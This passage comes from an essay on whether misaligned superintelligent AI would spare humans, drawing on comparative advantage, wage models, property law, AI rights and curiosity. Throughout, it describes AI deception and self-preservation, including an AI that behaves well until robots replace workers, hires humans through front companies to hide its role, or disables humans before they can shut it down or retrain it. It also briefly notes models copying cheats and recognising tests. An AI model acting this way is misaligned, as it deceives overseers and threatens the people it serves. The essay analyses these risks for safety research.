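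The behavior of rival superintelligences is much harder to predict. In the pricing games, the agents made money for their owners, as instructed, at the expense of outsiders. In a takeover, AIs would act against the people who instructed them, which an agent that raises prices for its owner might never do. The agents in these experiments also had nothing to gain for themselves, whereas AIs that seized power could keep what they took.

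Today's agents may also fail to enforce a cartel only because they haven't worked out how. The small models that Tran and Yu trained never learned on their own to punish a cheating rival with a price war, even though doing so would have been profitable. In each main training run, at most 23 of about 40,000 responses to cheating were price wars, so the models had almost no chance to learn that price wars worked. When the researchers forced some price wars into the training and treated them as the models' own choices, the models learned to wage them, but mostly in situations similar to the forced ones. An older algorithm that tried every price learned to wage price wars in 49 of 50 runs, with about 30 times as much experience. A superintelligence could presumably see the advantage without trial and error. It might also make binding deals with its rivals, which none of these experiments allowed.

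Greater ability need not have that effect. Claude Opus 5.5 is more capable than most of the models that copied their teammates' cheats, and it reported the problem every time. Its training may explain this better than its ability does. If so, a balance of power would again depend on developers giving AIs good values.

Researchers can at least track the trend by repeating the forced price cut with each new generation of models. If more models punish defectors, rival AIs are getting better at keeping a conspiracy together. Finding few that do would be weaker evidence of safety, because a sufficiently capable AI might recognise the test.

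## Would AIs trade with humans or need their work?

AIs that didn't restrain one another might still find humans worth trading with. Countries trade with weaker neighbours they could invade, and rich people pay poorer ones to clean their houses. According to the theory of comparative advantage, a superintelligence could gain from trading with us even if it did everything better than we do.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 parts or 100 reports, while a human can make 1 part or 10 reports. The AI is better at both tasks. But the AI gives up one part for each report it writes, while the human gives up only a tenth of a part. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in reports, meaning that the human gives up less of other goods to produce them.

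If the AI buys 10 reports for 5 parts, it saves enough time to make 10 parts, for a net gain of 5. The human ends the hour with 5 parts instead of 1, a gain of 4. Any price between 1 and 10 parts would leave both better off. This would still be true if the AI were a thousand times faster at both tasks, although 5 parts would then be a tiny fraction of its output.

### A worse doctor can still get the job

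The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs him anyway, because the venture capitalist's hours are limited and he can earn more by making deals. AI is similarly limited by computing power, or "compute". However much compute there is, using it for one job means not using it for another, and human brains don't need any.

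In Smith's example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, together they produce $2,200, so the human gets the job despite being a much worse doctor. Readers objected that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith replied that a richer society would want more from AI, so the value of its best use would keep rising. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes a similar case, reasoning that humans are short of time and AIs are short of compute.

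The argument could also apply to a misaligned AI. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to use all its chips for that and pay people to repair its cooling system.

Smith claimed only that this outcome was possible, and he stressed the point when he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026. His argument works only if something limits AI without also limiting humans. Compute may do this, because chip factories are hard to build and their cost has doubled about every four years. But AI also uses energy and land, which people need. Smith now says the economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and he wants laws to limit data centres.

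He also assumed that people own the AI and receive its profits, so his argument is much more useful for thinking about jobs in a society that humans still run than about an AI that has escaped their control. A law limiting data centres wouldn't help if nobody could make the AI obey it.

### Trade compared with theft

The theorem compares trade with no trade. It leaves out expropriation, which means taking the other party's resources instead of paying for them. Suppose the AI could make 20 parts from the food, land and energy that keep the human alive for an hour. It then has these options:

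| What the AI does | Its gain over leaving the human alone |
|---|---|
| Buys 10 reports for 5 parts | 5 parts |
| Buys 10 reports for just over 1 part | almost 9 parts |
| Forces the human to write 10 reports for nothing | 10 parts |
| Takes the resources that keep the human alive | 20 parts |

Taking the resources is better for the AI than even forced labour, because the human's work is worth at most 10 parts to it, while keeping the human alive uses 20.

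People would probably resist, so the AI would also lose something by taking. Laws that protect property would add to its losses if somebody could enforce them against it. But most of the losses from a conquest come at the start, while the gains continue. In the example, the AI gets 15 more parts an hour by taking than by trading at the price of 5. If it lost 15,000 parts in a war, it would make them up in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Trade would be the better choice if the AI had a serious chance of losing the war, or had little use for what humans need.

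The figure of 20 parts is invented, but keeping humans alive could well take a lot of resources by an AI's standards. A human body runs on only about 100 watts, but feeding an average person takes about a fifth of a hectare of cropland. Solar panels on that land could supply something like 10 kilowatts, enough to run several of today's most powerful AI chips day and night. If the AI wanted the land, a person would have to be more useful to it than those chips.

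Yudkowsky responds to the hope that AIs would trade with humans in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He accepts the theorem of comparative advantage and gives an example in which two countries trade hot dogs for buns, saving one country an hour of labour and the other five. But he objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. The theorem did not imply that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, since the land could be worth more to them than its inhabitants' work.

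Yudkowsky also compares paying a superintelligence for sunlight to selling a billionaire an Oreo for $77. The billionaire would have to value the cookie at $77 or more and be unable to get one for less elsewhere. Likewise, a superintelligence might be able to build a machine that writes reports for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

This refutes the claim that comparative advantage makes humans safe, but it doesn't show that an AI would always do better by stealing. Modern countries rarely gain much by conquering their trading partners, partly because war destroys factories and drives away the people who know how to run them. An AI would have a similar reason to keep the peace while it needed those people's knowledge, but that reason would be weak once it knew more than they did.

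### The ants that could clean a cafeteria

People often dismiss trade with AI by saying "we don't trade with ants". *We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that they misunderstand why we don't. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as clearing blocked pipes, digging tunnels and looking for leaks inside walls. Farmers have used them against pests since about the year 400. Force won't get us most of this work, since it only lets us kill the ants and take their dirt.

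Ants would be cheap to employ, too. A colony of a million eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if the food were sugar. Grace guesses they would work for $5. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. From the speed at which meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony could move about 70 grams of food a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

We can't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or promise them anything in return, and they may not be able to remember a deal. If we could tell them to leave the kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other. A superintelligence might have ideas we could never understand, but it could offer us a deal without them.

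Grace has found a real flaw in the ant comparison, but correcting it doesn't show that trade with humans would be profitable. Her ants are worth hiring because they produce more than they eat and can do things we can't. She accepts that AI will probably do everything humans do eventually, and that we will then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. She expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while, and notes that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way. That might save people's lives when an AI first wanted their land, if paying them to leave was cheaper than killing them. But they would need somewhere to go, and they could sell the land only once.

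### What happened to working horses

Even an AI that never stole anything could leave people unable to live on their wages. In the example, nobody would pay the human more than 10 parts for an hour's work. If an AI can turn the food, land and energy the human needs for that hour into 20 parts, it can outbid the human for those resources. The human then couldn't afford to eat, despite still having a comparative advantage in writing reports.

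Working horses were in a similar position. American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. They ate more than 20% of the food they helped to grow. According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, the land used to feed horses and mules peaked in 1915 at about 93 million acres, including 79 million for those on farms. That was roughly three acres for each farm horse or mule, which farmers could use for something else if they bought a tractor.

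Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reported for the US Department of Agriculture that the number of horses and mules fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958, a drop of about 87%. The decline sped up, from 44% over the twenty years to 1940 to 46% over the next ten and 57% over the next eight. A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs by up to half for some jobs. Some farmers still used horses for light work such as planting, but in 1956 about two-thirds of the farms that worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days.

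Many American farm horses became pet food, though Smith and Yudkowsky both mention the glue factory. The number slaughtered for pet food equalled 6% of the year's fall in the horse and mule population in 1940, and 49% in 1956. Meanwhile, the country got richer. White estimates that without the tractor, the United States would have been almost 10% poorer in 1955.

*What About the Horses* points out that humans, unlike horses, can use technology and capital. A farmer with a tractor can cultivate far more land than a farmer with a plough, but a tractor doesn't make a horse more productive. A reader of the essay replied that this advantage would stop helping humans once AIs could outperform them at everything. Tractors made farmers more productive because someone had to drive them, which isn't true of self-driving tractors.

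People can also own property and vote, which may matter more than their ability to use tools. Horses could do neither, and they would have been much safer if they had owned land.

### What would work pay in an economy run by AI?

*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes that comparative advantage isn't enough to predict wages, the number of jobs or who will get the gains. That requires a model of the whole economy.

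The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, supposes that AI can do every job, including physical work, if it has enough compute. Compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing. In this economy, a person's wage can't stay above

*wage cap = compute needed to do the person's work × value of a unit of compute*

Suppose an AI needs 50 units of compute to do an hour of a plumber's work, and each unit could produce 40 cents of value elsewhere. The plumber can earn at most $20 an hour, because customers would use the AI above that price. If better software cut the requirement to 5 units, the cap would fall to $2.

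Restrepo proves that, in his model, AI eventually does every kind of "bottleneck" work, meaning work that growth can't do without. People may do some of it too, but none of it is left to them alone. Suppose humans did all the repairs and AIs did everything else. As compute grew, the AIs would produce more and more, but the amount of repair work would stay the same and hold back the whole economy, so it would pay to have AIs do repairs as well. People might keep other jobs to themselves, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, but only while their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

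Smith expected the value of compute to rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, it settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing. But in his version where AI does scientific research, the equations imply that wages keep rising as technology improves. Smith could therefore be right about growing wages for as long as AI keeps making discoveries.

Either way, labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all computers together might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of all computation, even using the higher estimate for brains.

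A tiny share of a huge economy could still be a good income. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In an efficient market, they would earn at least that much outside the zone.

This proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed farmland, it would have to compete with the AI economy for land. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that combined income from wages and land would still rise. The second point is reassuring only for people who own land and can keep it, since an AI that expropriated them would take that income too.

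Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no automation. Today's economy already has a lot, so the proof doesn't show that workers would gain from this point on. Materials such as rare earth minerals might also remain scarce, and the owners of AI might become powerful enough to change how society divides its income.

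Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance of wages falling below the cost of survival at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within 100. Barnett is one of the critics who consider the case for doom unfalsifiable, so he isn't someone who expects disaster from every direction. He treats AIs as extra workers and models output as

*Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ*

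where *A* is technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land. The three exponents add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, wages fall by half. Twice as good a technology would cancel the fall, so wages needn't collapse soon.

Barnett expects technology to reach physical limits in the long run. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, more AIs competing for the same land and energy would push wages down. In the past, wages couldn't stay below the cost of feeding a worker, because workers starved and labour became scarce. AI workers would remove that floor, since running one might cost much less than feeding a human.

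Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) also finds that wages could collapse and then recover as AI speeds up research. It warns that resources in fixed supply will probably limit growth eventually.

Barnett says people need not starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. This is plausible if humans still own much of the economy or control governments. But they would then survive because of their property or political power, rather than because AIs need their work.

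### Who would run the power stations?

A more modest argument is that AIs can't get rid of us because they need us to keep them running. This is true for now. An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would soon lose its electricity, because power stations need fuel and repairs. Chip factories also rely on skilled staff and on suppliers in many countries. Robots weld cars and move goods around warehouses, and companies are trying out humanoid robots, but people still do most of the varied physical work, such as finding and replacing a leaking valve in an old power station.

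Moving around and handling objects has long been harder for machines than some things that people find difficult, such as playing chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this paradox to Restrepo's model of the economy and finds that human labour persists, even as compute grows without limit, if there is at least one essential physical task that machines can't do with any amount of compute. If automating the task just takes a very large amount of compute, people keep doing it only while compute remains limited. It is hard to name a physical task that no machine could ever do, because human bodies are themselves physical systems and already do all of these tasks.

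An AI also wouldn't have to take over all the work people do. Thompson and colleagues point out that an economy can grow indefinitely once AI can do a sufficient subset of tasks. An AI that didn't care about people could do without restaurants, schools and hospitals. It would need machines that could supply its power, repair one another and build more machines. Building them would still be an enormous project, since it includes mining and chip-making, but a much smaller one than automating the whole economy.

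*Learning More from Horse Employment History* uses a toy model to explore how long machines would take to become as cost-effective as workers when some technology helps workers and other technology replaces them. Suppose a worker starts out ten times as cost-effective as a machine and improves by 2% a year. A machine that improves by 10% a year catches up in about 30 years, and one that improves by 50% a year catches up in about six. Nobody knows which rate is closer for robots, and we can't infer it from how fast AI improves at programming. Robots need real-world testing and factories take time to build, although AI can help design both.

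Once a robot can do a job well, it may soon cost less than a human worker. A reader of the same essay suggested spreading the price of a humanoid robot over three years of work at 16 to 20 hours a day. At 18 hours a day, the robot would work nearly 20,000 hours, so it would be cheaper than a person paid $20 an hour if it cost less than about $394,000 to buy and run.

Thompson and colleagues are more cautious, citing a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate concerns businesses trying to save money, but an AI that wanted to be free of human control might accept robots that cost ten times as much as workers.

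Humans might also still be needed to check AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification is the true bottleneck to growth, because unchecked AI labour can produce things that look useful but damage the economy. This gives companies a good reason to keep people involved, but a misaligned AI would judge the work by its own goals and wouldn't need a human to tell it whether they had been met.

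An AI's need for human workers would give people time, but that time runs out as they build machines to replace themselves. Companies have strong reasons to automate power stations and factories, and an AI that planned to take over later would only have to behave well and help them. It wouldn't need to build robots in secret if people were already building them.

Being needed does not make people free, either. Slave owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, and used violence to keep them working. After the Black Death, labour became so scarce in England that wages rose despite laws to hold them down, but workers there could leave for an employer who paid more. People might not have that choice if one AI, or several acting together, controlled all the jobs. An AI might also need only a small fraction of the world's eight billion people.

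Workers could threaten to cut off the AI's power, but they would first have to realise that the AI was dangerous. An AI could hire them through ordinary companies, so that the technicians repairing its power supply didn't know they were working for it. Workers might also hesitate to shut down a grid that kept their own hospitals and water pumps running. Governments could make the threat more credible by giving data centres separate power supplies, with manual switches that no AI can reach. This would work until AIs could build their own power supplies.

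## Would AIs respect human law and property?

If machines did all the work, people might still live on rents, dividends and savings, as retirees do now. The economist Robin Hanson thinks good law matters more for this than giving AIs the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares a world of superhuman robots to a foreign country where you have to retire. He argues that you would look for a country with low prices, some people you liked, and laws that kept the others from robbing you, rather than study surveys of what its people believe.

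AIs that traded with each other would need contracts and property too. If they relied on the same courts and banks as humans, robbing humans would put their own property in doubt. Hanson makes this point in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by computer copies of human brains, or "ems". He writes that we don't kill retirees and take their savings partly because this would threaten the legal and financial system we all rely on. Humans would start out owning everything the new economy grew from, so as a group they could stay rich.

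This reassurance requires people to own something, though it doesn't require AIs to care about people or need their work. The poorer half of humanity owns only about 2% of the world's wealth, so many people would depend on relatives, charity or the state. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson accepts that richer neighbours can outbid you for scarce things such as sea views, and that war and theft still happen.

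### Why the strong might keep the law

Katja Grace at first doubted that law could restrain AIs far more powerful than humans, but partly changed her mind. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, she treats law as a promise by a very large group to defend any member that others try to dominate. An AI that wanted to rob humans would have to persuade a majority, weighted by power, to break the promise at the same time. Anyone it approached might report it. Those who joined would also have to worry about being robbed next, because the precedent would make another robbery easier to organise.

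For example, suppose ten equally strong AIs own 9 units of wealth each and humans own 10. If the AIs rob the humans and share the proceeds, each gains 1 unit. But each could lose its own 9 units in a later robbery, so an AI gains by joining only if doing so raises that risk by less than about 11 percentage points. By this reasoning, humans would be safer if they owned less. If they owned just 1 unit out of 100, each AI would gain a tenth of a unit, and an added risk of about 1 percentage point would be enough to deter it.

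Grace thinks this protection could fail in two ways. An AI stronger than everyone else combined wouldn't need a majority. And if an obvious line separated humans from AIs, robbing humans might look like a special case that set no precedent. She therefore thinks we would be safer among many kinds of AI, including mixtures of human and machine, and she warns against separate laws for each group. Hanson also wants humans and AIs to live mixed together under the same institutions.

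Even a reliable legal system might not last long enough. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that Hanson's ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the chance per human year would be about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and could say little about what would follow the age of em, which might last a year or two.

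Caplan's calculation assumes the risk is the same in every generation, but laws that have lasted a long time may be harder to overturn. Even so, his figures imply about 100 generations per human year. To keep the total risk below 1% over a human century, the risk per generation would have to be less than one in a million.

### The farmer's eggs and the city of mice

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AIs might need property rules, but deny that those rules would have to include us. Their argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* has four steps:

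1. A single AI might dominate the world and have nobody to make contracts with.
2. If there were several, they could agree to leave one another's things alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans.
3. An AI that robbed humans wouldn't lose the trust of other AIs. Nobody thinks a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from his hen.
4. AIs might not have to rely on reputation anyway, if they could inspect each other's minds.

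The example of the hen is a good answer to the claim that a thief must be untrustworthy to everyone. But humans would start as the registered owners of nearly everything, while human law never treated the hen as an owner. AIs would have bought many of their own possessions from us, so cancelling our ownership might cast doubt on those purchases. They could avoid this problem by agreeing to recognise everything that AIs held on a certain date, if they could all agree on the date and trust each other not to cancel AIs' ownership later.

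Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city that belongs to ordinary mice when it is founded. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. They own most of the property, and the law requires the human residents to obey them. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans will end up with almost all the power, though nobody can predict when the revolution will happen or what form the next government will take.

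If mice legally owned property, they would keep it only as long as humans chose to let them, because mice can't understand their rights or notice a theft. The example shows that legal ownership offers no protection unless someone enforces it. But it assumes that humans would be as helpless against AIs as mice are against humans, and that nobody powerful would have a reason to protect them. People can read a contract, and might be able to hire an honest AI as a lawyer.

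Helpless owners sometimes keep their property. A baby can inherit a house because adults run the courts and care about babies. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley died in 2007, she left $12 million in trust for her dog, Trouble. A judge cut this to $2 million, but the remaining money was fairly safe because the people in charge respected Helmsley's wishes. AIs might have no such reason to respect human wishes.

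### When the weak kept their property

American courts once drew the kind of line that Grace fears. In 1823 the Supreme Court considered a dispute over land in Illinois that one side had bought from Native Americans and the other from the federal government. The court ruled for the government's buyer, holding that Native Americans could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. Settlers kept relying on property law among themselves while they took Native land.

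The Cherokee understood the law and used it well, but nobody with enough power would enforce it for them. They had treaties, farms and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia still gave their land to its white citizens by lottery. In 1838 the army drove out most of the remaining Cherokee, and thousands died.

Robbing a minority can damage trust in property more widely, as Hanson expects. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) give an example from Portugal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Foreigners then became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't recover a debt from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned. But the Inquisition carried on, because it kept the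 money while the lost trade hurt the whole country. A group of AIs might do the same if it gained more from robbing humans than it lost in damaged trust.

In other cases, weaker groups have kept their property. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreigners in the United States can't vote in federal elections, yet American courts enforce their contracts. Governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily that the companies' property becomes worthless, because the governments would lose the benefits of doing business with them. In 1971, when Alaska Natives' land claims were blocking a pipeline that oil companies wanted to build, Congress gave Alaska Natives 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion in return for dropping their claims to the rest of the state.

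Foreign investors and Alaska Natives had claims that courts would uphold, and powerful people stood to lose if the courts ignored those claims. The Cherokee also had such a claim, but not enough powerful people on their side. We would start with good legal claims, but once AIs held most of the power, we would also need some of them to be worse off if our property were taken.

Trade can create such an interest. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These studies involve groups of people with similar abilities, so they are weak evidence about trade with a superintelligence.

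### Why AIs might need rights

Hanson's argument depends on AIs having property to protect, but under current law an AI owns nothing. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, where Barnett and colleagues also work, writes in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI without legal standing "has nothing to lose but its chains". An AI with wages and savings could lose them in a revolution. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its pay and buy paperclips. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he recommends property rights as a good way to reduce the risk of "violent robot revolution".

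Salib and Goldstein use game theory to make a similar case. They consider AIs of "moderate power", which could seriously fight humanity but couldn't be sure of winning without heavy losses. A company can legally delete or retrain its AI whenever it likes, and it would rather have an AI that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%. A misaligned AI therefore has a reason to disable humans before they disable it. The threat of punishment won't deter it, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

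In their model, each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. An attack by humans could mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The payoffs are invented, and what matters is how they compare:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

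If the AI leaves humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. In this prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

Salib and Goldstein think that promising not to delete AIs would be a fragile solution. Suppose a successful attack, in which humans force an AI to work for them, is worth 5,000 to the humans, and they give up part of that to treat the AI better. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. Humans will prefer this arrangement only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Giving the AI 1,500, for example, would meet both conditions. But if a successful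 attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work, because the two sides would need more than 4,000 between them. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't provide the time.

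A single treaty against attacking wouldn't work, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, and the gains add up. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 deals are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. The payoffs become:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans trade | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

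Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade. But it still does best by attacking if it expects an attack, so the rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together but will go after smaller game alone if they don't trust each other.

How much the two sides need to trust each other depends on how much trade is worth. If it is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the chance of an attack by the other side is below 50%. If it is worth 15,000, the chance can be as high as about 90%. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights before AIs are dangerous. At that stage humans could force AIs to work for them, so giving up that option by granting rights would be a sign that humans meant to cooperate.

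### When trade stops being enough

The result depends on trade staying worthwhile for a long time. Salib and Goldstein assume that each side values future gains as much as present ones. They write that without this assumption, more rounds would generally be enough to restore the result, but that isn't always true. If an AI values each round 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 to it, well below the 5,000 from an attack. A patient AI would face the same problem if each round had a 0.1% chance of ending trade for good.

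The model also treats 5,000 as an attacker's total payoff, including whatever it has already earned from trade. A real AI could trade for years, keep its earnings and attack once it had little more to gain from trade. Trade would also make humans richer, so an attacker would have more to take.

Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights would stop protecting people if AIs no longer found human labour valuable. They hope comparative advantage will postpone this, but admit it might not if AIs were short of something people also need, such as energy.

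They also accept that an AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to win. They would therefore ban AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. AIs would have to report how they used their computing power, and would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Humans could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, so that the AIs would lose a lot even if they won.

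These precautions make sense, but they would put AIs under different laws from humans, which Grace warns against. The AIs might also be better than their regulators at finding loopholes.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs these rights would still be worth the risk, because conflict is practically certain without the rights and granting them could at worst delay it. This argument follows from modeling the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and they admit that other games might describe it. If AIs without property would mostly have been peaceful, giving them the means to buy weapons could make a war more likely.

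The rights matter least for an AI that could easily win a war against humans. The better its chances of winning, the less it would need to offer humans in a peaceful settlement. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of all resources, it would have a reason to keep the peace only if humans settled for less than about 2% of the resources. Salib and Goldstein conclude that if an AI had nothing to fear from a war and nothing to gain from trade, granting it rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way."

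## Would AIs keep humans in order to study them?

An AI with nothing to fear from humans and nothing to gain from trading with them might still find them interesting. Elon Musk has relied on this hope since he founded the AI company xAI in 2023. He said that year that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", according to Fortune (2023). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

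Musk gave a fuller version in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious about everything in it, including humanity's future. He thinks killing everyone wouldn't make sense for such an AI, because it would gain only the material for slightly more robots, much like the ones it already had, and would never find out how humanity might have developed.

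Musk doesn't expect people to stay in charge. He told Patel that it would be foolish to think humans could control a million times more intelligence than their own, and pointed out that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set aside protected areas for them instead. In July he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that truth-seeking and curiosity matter most for AI safety, and that an AI with both "will foster humanity", although the risk is "not zero". So even if Musk is right, humanity would survive but no longer be in charge.

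SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), prepared for its first public sale of shares, describes xAI's model Grok as a truth-seeking AI built on Musk's mission "to enable humanity to understand the universe". When Musk told Patel that xAI's mission was to understand the universe, he left out the part about enabling humanity to do so. This makes a big difference, because an AI could understand the universe without humans, but it couldn't enable humans to understand anything if they were dead.

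### An AI that loves simple explanations

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has a similar hope and a more exact idea of curiosity. For decades his lab has had AIs that set their own goals "like little artificial scientists", he says in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*. In a theory he published in 2010, a curious AI earns a reward whenever it finds a shorter way to describe what it has observed:

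*reward = length of the old description − length of the new one*

Suppose a table of planetary positions fills 1,000 pages. An AI that discovers the law of gravity might need only 10 pages to produce the same table, so it gets a reward of 990, one for each page saved. It would get no reward for 1,000 pages of random digits, because no rule can shorten them, and no further reward for the planets once it had explained them fully.

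Humans also like to find short explanations for complicated things. According to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Schmidhuber believed that an AI that wanted to make things as simple as possible would end up loving humans because they are so good at simplifying. The Hindu published an interview with him titled *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*.

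But Schmidhuber gave the consulting firm BCG a different reason for not fearing AI. He said most beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves, which implies that AIs would mostly be interested in other AIs. His formula also implies that they would get bored with us. If an AI shortened its description of humanity by 400 pages in the first year, 40 in the second and 4 in the third, it would soon get more reward from studying something else. And an AI much better than us at finding explanations wouldn't need ours.

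### The AI that valued symmetry

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if a goal isn't about humans, humans will almost never be the most efficient way to achieve it. They think this is hard to see with goals like "truth" and "beauty" because those words sound nice, so they imagine an AI that values symmetry instead.

Someone could argue that an AI that valued symmetry would keep us alive because our bodies are symmetrical and we make many symmetrical objects, such as wheels. But the AI could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical, or build factories that make symmetrical objects faster than our civilisation does.

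Suppose the AI values symmetry, but judges it so oddly that nothing scores higher than a human. It would still have no reason to keep the humans who are alive now. It could clone the most symmetrical person, or genetically engineer better ones, and keep them in whatever conditions used the fewest resources, much as farmers keep hens in cages to get cheap eggs. Suppose a free person uses 100 units of resources and scores 1 for symmetry, while a modified clone in storage uses 2 units and scores 1.5. With the resources needed for one free person, the AI could keep 50 clones with a total score of 75.

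The same reasoning applies to an AI that values truth. It could learn more from telescopes and particle accelerators than from listening to us, and if it only wanted a large number of truths, it could do sums forever. After Musk said that humans are more interesting than rocks, Patel similarly objected that we are less interesting than whatever the AI could turn us into. I think Patel's comparison is the relevant one, because an AI that could remake the solar system would have options besides humans and rocks.

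Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the reply doesn't work against an AI that cares about our welfare for its own sake. Musk sometimes seems to want such an AI. He told Patel that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness, and the Chinese site Huxiu reported that in December 2026 he suggested AI could aim to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. These goals are about humans, so they may well protect us better than curiosity would. But our safety then depends on developers giving an AI the right values, and much less on whether the AI finds us interesting.

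### Curious about what?

Giving an AI the right kind of curiosity might be just as hard. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander imagines that Musk rewards an AI whenever it acts curious. The AI explores the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. But it might have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and the easiest way to be sure of every position is to empty the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because new people would make the world more complicated.

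Alexander also worries about an AI that equates interest with complexity, since random noise is more complex than people are. Schmidhuber's formula avoids this problem because it gives no reward for noise, but an AI trained on examples of curious behaviour might learn a different formula. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues that making an AI maximally curious is essentially as difficult as giving it good values, and wouldn't turn out well for us anyway.

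Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey.

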